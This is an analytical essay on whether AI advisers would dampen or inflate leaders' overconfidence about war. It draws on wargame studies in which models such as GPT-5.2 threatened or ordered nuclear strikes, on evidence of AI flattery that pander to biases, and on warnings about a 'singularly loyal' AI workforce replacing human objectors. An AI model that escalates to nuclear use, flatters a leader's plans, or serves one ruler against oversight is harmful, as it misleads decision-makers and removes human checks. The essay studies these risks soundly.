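In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time to the other models. With a deadline, it became willing to use nuclear weapons. In one game, it was behind on the final turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Like Japan's leaders in 1941, it chose a dangerous gamble over what it described as certain loss. Such a choice does not require an inflated view of one's own strength. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

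The clearest signs of overconfidence are in the models' judgments of their opponents' resolve. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-last turn. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without acting on it, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini expected its nuclear superiority to deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons, and lost when GPT-5.2 used them anyway.

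These examples do not show that all three models share a bias. Payne reports an "optimism bias" of between 135 and 179 points for each model, but he calculated it only from turns on which the model had underestimated its opponent, so the average was bound to show underestimation. A study that looks only at wars will tend to find optimism for a similar reason. Across all turns, only GPT-5.2 predicted less aggression from its opponents than they showed.

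GPT-5.2 was also the most restrained model in games without a deadline, whereas Gemini expected more aggression than its opponents showed and often behaved aggressively itself. With only three models, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it fits Johnson's argument about exaggerated threats better than his argument about positive illusions. A player who expects restraint from an opponent may see less reason to attack.

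### Nuclear choices without a score

Jensen and colleagues tested models without having them compete. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. Eight American and Chinese models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B) each recommended a course of action from a fixed list. The researchers gave each model every version of every scenario five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

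In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Most of these recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its responses, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58 percent).

The 1.9 percent figure is a share of decisions, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of games. His games averaged about 31 decisions by the two players together. If each decision independently had a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include at least one nuclear strike. Some of the difference therefore comes from counting games instead of decisions. The scoring, the scenarios and the presence of an opponent may account for the rest.

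The models' answers also varied with the wording of the scenario and the country they were advising. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three recommended them more often when the scenario included sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues point out that giving different countries different advice may be strategically sensible, and their experiment has no correct answers to judge the advice against.

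The models were also inconsistent. When a model received the same escalation prompt five times, all five responses agreed in only 43 percent of cases. An official who asks once may assume that the answer is the only one the model would give, and so be too certain of it, an error known as overprecision. A leader who wants a particular answer could also keep asking until he gets it. If a model recommends force one time in five, a leader who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

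Since the models chose policies and did not estimate the chance of victory, this experiment cannot show whether they overrate the side they advise. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same facts about two armies and asking it to advise each government in turn. If the model gave each a 60 percent chance of winning, its advice could create mutual optimism even if both governments started with the same information.

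### Officials' estimates of their own side

None of these experiments measured how AI advice changes senior officials' estimates of their own side's strength. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating their aircraft experiment with mid-career and senior officers, which would show whether the cadets' results apply to them. But the task is to identify an aircraft, so it would not test whether officers overrate their own country.

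A better test would give officers the same file on a dispute between two imaginary countries, A and B. Some officers would advise A and others B, and each would estimate the chance that their side would win. Randomly chosen officers would then consult an AI model while the rest reread the file, and everyone would estimate again. In a war that one side must win, the average estimates for A and B should add up to 100 percent. Private information could not explain a higher total, because everyone would have read the same file.

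A third group of officers, who advised neither country, would each judge either A's chance or B's. Friedman found that officials' estimates for two opposite statements add up to more than 100 percent even when they have no stake in either. This group would therefore show how much of the excess came from the wording of the question. Any further excess among the advisers would be evidence that they overrated their own side. Comparing officers who consulted the AI with those who did not would show whether its advice increased or reduced that error.

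## Arguments on whether powerful AI would dampen or inflate overconfidence

A leader whose state has far more capable AI than its rivals would have better tools for estimating his chances in a war, but also a new reason to think those chances are good. Nobody has measured which effect matters more, so the debate rests on arguments, a few related experiments and the history of earlier weapons.

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller (2024) introduced twelve articles on how AI might influence decisions to wage war, an influence they consider inevitable. They introduced thirteen more in *Computer says, “war”* (2026). Both papers focus on existing systems. Other writers discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people.

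### Three questions about an AI advantage

Whether the leader is overconfident depends on whether the advantage is real and whether he correctly judges its size and what it can achieve politically.

A lead in AI research may give an army little advantage. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI interviewed national security experts, who often said that the ability of armed forces to absorb the technology matters most. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared an army that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

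An advantage in AI is hard to measure because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that assessments of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, which could lead to war through mutual optimism.

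Fearon argues in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that even a large and obvious advantage may bring little political influence. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons.

A leader can judge his military advantage correctly and still be overconfident about the war. Suppose AI gives him an 80 percent chance of defeating the enemy's army, and he knows this. He also thinks victory would have a 90 percent chance of producing the government he wants, when the real figure is 50 percent. He would then put his overall chance of success at 72 percent, when it is really 40 percent. American leaders made a similar mistake in Iraq in 2003, when they judged the battle fairly well but the occupation badly.

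### Reasons to expect less overconfidence

An AI system, unlike a leader, can make enough forecasts for a government to measure its calibration and discount its advice accordingly.

According to Fearon, military planners mostly want to predict events for which no real test data exist. AGI might improve their models, but he thinks it would be very hard to tell whether the forecasts had become better or highly misleading. A system with an excellent record on elections and ceasefires could still be wrong about an invasion. Leaders also choose which questions to ask. A leader can ask whether his army will take the enemy's capital, get an accurate and encouraging answer, and never ask what will happen over the next three years.

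AI could also simulate a planned war many times, with different weather, losses and enemy responses. A leader who had pictured only a successful campaign would see how it might fail. In Erskine and Miller's 2026 collection, Vold argues that AI could help commanders to visualise their options and offset the effects of tiredness and emotion.

But simulations can all share the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 simulated invasions assume that the enemy's population will not resist, and 90 percent of them succeed. The margin of error from chance alone is about 0.6 percentage points. If there is really a 40 percent chance of resistance, and the invasion would then succeed only 20 percent of the time, its true chance of success is

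0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Running more simulations would reduce the margin of error without correcting the assumption, so the leader could become more certain of a figure that is 28 points too high.

*The Prompt War* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model decided whether to intervene militarily in 640 scenarios, each run 100 times. The strongest predictors of intervention were high domestic support and a high probability of success. Both are reasonable to consider, but the scenarios stated them. If a government used a model this way, the official who entered the probability of success could largely determine the advice.

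Another argument is that AI has no career or family to protect, so it has no reason to fear a leader's anger as Saddam Hussein's ministers did. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AGI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. However, the people who build, sell and operate the system do have careers to protect. A supplier that wants its contract renewed may adjust the system to suit the customer, and a leader can replace software more quietly than he can dismiss a general.

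A president may also be able to choose between AI systems. Erskine and Miller expect America's 18 rival intelligence organisations to develop their own tools, which could give him competing assessments. Disagreement between the assessments would be a useful warning if he saw them all. Suppose five systems put the chance of victory at 40, 50, 55, 60 and 70 percent, and the average is correct. If an aide passes on only the highest figure and the president believes it, he will be 15 percentage points too optimistic.

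### Estimates that both sides can inspect

Correcting a leader's estimate can make war more likely. In the bargaining example, suppose A's lead in AI gives it a 75 percent chance of victory. Without AI advice, A's leaders would have guessed 60 percent, while B's leaders think A's chance is 50 percent. That gap of 10 points leaves room for a deal. If AI advice raises A's estimate to the correct 75 percent, A will demand at least 0.65 of the province, but B will offer no more than 0.60. A deal is then impossible unless A can convince B that the new estimate is right.

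In her essay for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests bringing such estimates together by having governments and companies run separate simulations but agree on how to test them, which assumptions to enter and how to present the results. She argues that even partial agreement about what would happen in a crisis could make diplomacy easier.

In the simple bargaining model, a shared estimate of who would win can help two sides avoid war even if it is wrong. If both believe that A has an 80 percent chance of winning when the true chance is 50 percent, A will accept a share as low as 0.70 and B will offer up to 0.90. They can settle within that range, though B may give away far too much.

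Kreps acknowledges that a government may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its information while its rival hides some, and that a shared system could compound false assumptions. Her proposal also faces the problem Fearon described in 1995, because a government that can gain by bluffing has little reason to enter honest figures. Inspection would help less with secret weapons and war plans than with facts that both sides can check.

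### Reasons to expect more overconfidence

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that current AI systems "readily pander to human biases". Experiments on sycophancy give some support to the fear that agreeable advice makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Erskine and Miller add that people who mistake fluent language for human judgement may trust a system too much, which adds to the usual risk of automation bias.

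Leaders have always had flatterers, however, and an AI flatterer may be easier to detect. Officials can give a system the same facts twice, saying first that the plan is the leader's and then that it is a rival's. They can measure how much its answer changes and discount its advice accordingly. Some leaders may also pay little attention to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. It is therefore doubtful that they would let AI decide, but they could still enjoy hearing from it that their own decisions are right.

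AI might also replace many of the people who could object to a war or refuse to carry it out. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a leader could create a "singularly loyal" AI workforce, perhaps in control of robot and drone armies. Fewer people would then see the plan, and copies of one model are a poor substitute for them. In the earlier example, five independent advisers together had an 83 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw. Five copies that all notice it or all miss it would have only a 30 percent chance, the same as a single adviser.

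Subordinates' objections can correct a leader's beliefs, while their refusal to obey can stop a war even if his beliefs do not change. A leader with an obedient machine army could therefore start more wars without being any more overconfident. But human subordinates are an unreliable safeguard, as Saddam's were. An AI system that reported its objections to a cabinet or parliament might do better, but only if the leader allowed it.

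A third danger is that AI could give leaders a stronger sense of control. A leader who can watch a war on a screen and receive new options within seconds may think he can stop it whenever he likes. Feeling powerful has made people overconfident in experiments, which suggests that this is possible, though none of the experiments involved AI. Rendall and colleagues think miscalculation could be especially likely when leaders must quickly absorb huge amounts of AI-generated information.

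Fearon describes how AI could instead reduce confidence. If it makes military computer systems easier to break into, commanders will be less sure that their own will work. He thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides were about equally vulnerable. But it would restrain only leaders who knew about the danger, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation without realising that its enemy had already compromised its systems.

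Finally, a new weapon has no record in war that could correct exaggerated hopes. The defence analyst Karl Mueller (2025) lists "hubris" and "perceived invincibility" among the motives that competition over AI might create or strengthen. He argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close anyone is to building it.

The lack of a record can also make leaders too sceptical. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction. Erskine and Miller point out that AI could make leaders more confident in their nuclear advantages or less confident that their own nuclear forces would survive an attack. Fear might drive a leader to strike first, as might the expectation of an easy victory.

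### Cheaper wars without misjudgement

AI could make war more attractive even to a leader who judges everything correctly. The experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could make war less politically damaging and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. If drones replace soldiers, for example, a leader may rightly expect fewer deaths on his own side and fewer protests at home.

In the bargaining example, suppose AI reduces A's cost of war from 0.10 to 0.02, while B's remains 0.10. A gap of more than 12 points between their estimates is now enough to prevent a deal, where before it took more than 20. Errors that were once harmless can now cause war, although nobody has become more overconfident. But if A's leaders expect a cost of 0.02 and the true cost is 0.10, they are overconfident.

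AI could also lead a weaker rival to attack without any misjudgement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that states may fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose B has an even chance of victory today, but will have only a 10 percent chance once A completes a powerful AI system. If B's losses from war equal 0.10 of the province's value, B can expect a net 0.40 from fighting now and nothing from fighting later. A can promise to leave B 0.40 of the province, but B has no way to hold A to that promise. Like Moltke in 1914, B's leaders may attack because they expect their position to get worse.

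### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. American leaders had a real advantage, and some of them expected it to help in negotiations.

President Harry Truman was meeting Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam in July 1945 when he received a full report on the first successful atomic bomb test. War Secretary Henry Stimson's diary, reproduced in *U.S. State Department (July 22, 1945)*, records that Churchill had found Truman "much fortified" and very firm with the Russians. This is evidence that the bomb made Truman more confident, but it does not show what he thought the bomb would achieve.

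Secretary of State James Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union more cooperative, and opposed working with the Soviets on atomic energy, according to a history published by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Stimson wanted to offer the Soviets a direct agreement under which both countries might stop work on atomic weapons. He warned that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase their distrust. State Department minutes from October 1945 record Byrnes saying he had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation to the president.

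The foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London from 11 September to 2 October (U.S. State Department, *First Session of the Council of Foreign Ministers*). Stimson wrote that Byrnes went there with "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, mocked the threat by asking Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference made little progress, and OSTI says Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

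Truman's position was less consistent. He told Stimson that he agreed with taking Russia into America's confidence. But on 3 October he proposed starting talks with Britain and Canada on controlling the bomb, and five days later he said that the United States would not share the engineering details.

Byrnes seems to have been right that the advantage was real but wrong about its political value. A threat of war over a minor dispute is hard to believe even when victory is certain. Suppose the disputed terms are worth 0.05 to the United States and its losses in a war would be 0.50. Even if it won, it would be 0.45 worse off, so Soviet leaders could safely ignore the threat.

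The evidence against Byrnes has limits. Stimson, who described the "implied threat", was arguing against him. The ministers' meeting also broke down in a dispute over whether France and China should take part in negotiating peace treaties with Germany's former allies, so it might have failed even without the bomb.

American officials also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Officials had therefore overestimated the advantage itself, because an advantage that will soon disappear is worth less.

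The American atomic monopoly is a poor guide to AI in several ways. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the bomb could do, whereas a rival may not know how far behind it is in AI. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, but China and Russia have them now, so Fearon's argument suggests that an AI lead would give the United States even less power to coerce them. However, a state could use AI in small or secret attacks, and might find it easier to make credible threats with AI than with atomic bombs. Most importantly, AI can advise leaders and the bomb could not, so the monopoly can show how a leader misjudges a new weapon, but not how advice from the same technology would affect his judgment.

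Byrnes learned in three weeks at a conference, without a war, that he had expected too much of his advantage. A leader who first tests an AI advantage in negotiations may also learn this without fighting a war.

### When each effect should dominate

These arguments suggest that whether AI reduces or increases a leader's overconfidence depends on how familiar the question is and who controls the process, but nobody has tested this. AI should reduce overconfidence when the question resembles many others on which the system has a good record, when people the leader does not control choose the system and its assumptions, and when those people, or others able to object, also see the answer. It should increase overconfidence when the war is unlike anything in the record and the leader controls the whole process.

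The same system could therefore have opposite effects in two countries. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that rulers of personalistic regimes are freer to act on their psychological tendencies, including overconfidence. Such rulers would also find it easier to choose an agreeable AI adviser and hide any answers they dislike. An elected leader with a small, secretive war cabinet could do much the same.

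Researchers could look for the effects in the records of several governments, comparing decisions made with AI advice to similar decisions made without it.

| What to compare | If AI reduces overconfidence | If AI increases overconfidence | If AI only makes war cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stated chances and how often they succeed | Excess optimism shrinks | Excess optimism grows | No change |
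| Expected and actual losses | Leaders underestimate losses less | Leaders underestimate losses more | Both fall by about the same amount |
| Leaders' response when the AI's estimate is unfavourable | They often change or drop the plan | They ask again, change the assumptions or hide the estimate | They drop the plan only if it is still not worth the lower cost |

These comparisons would have to include plans that leaders abandoned and crises that ended peacefully to avoid a selection effect. Counting wars would not be enough either, because cheaper fighting could lead to more wars even if leaders' judgement improved.

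AI may make it easier to collect evidence of its own effect on leaders' confidence. A conversation between a leader and a trusted general often leaves no record, but a computer system can automatically save and date each question, assumption and answer. Historians could then see how many times a leader consulted the system and whether his estimate of his chances rose afterwards. This would work only if the government kept the logs, and a leader who wanted to hide an unfavourable forecast would have reason to delete them.
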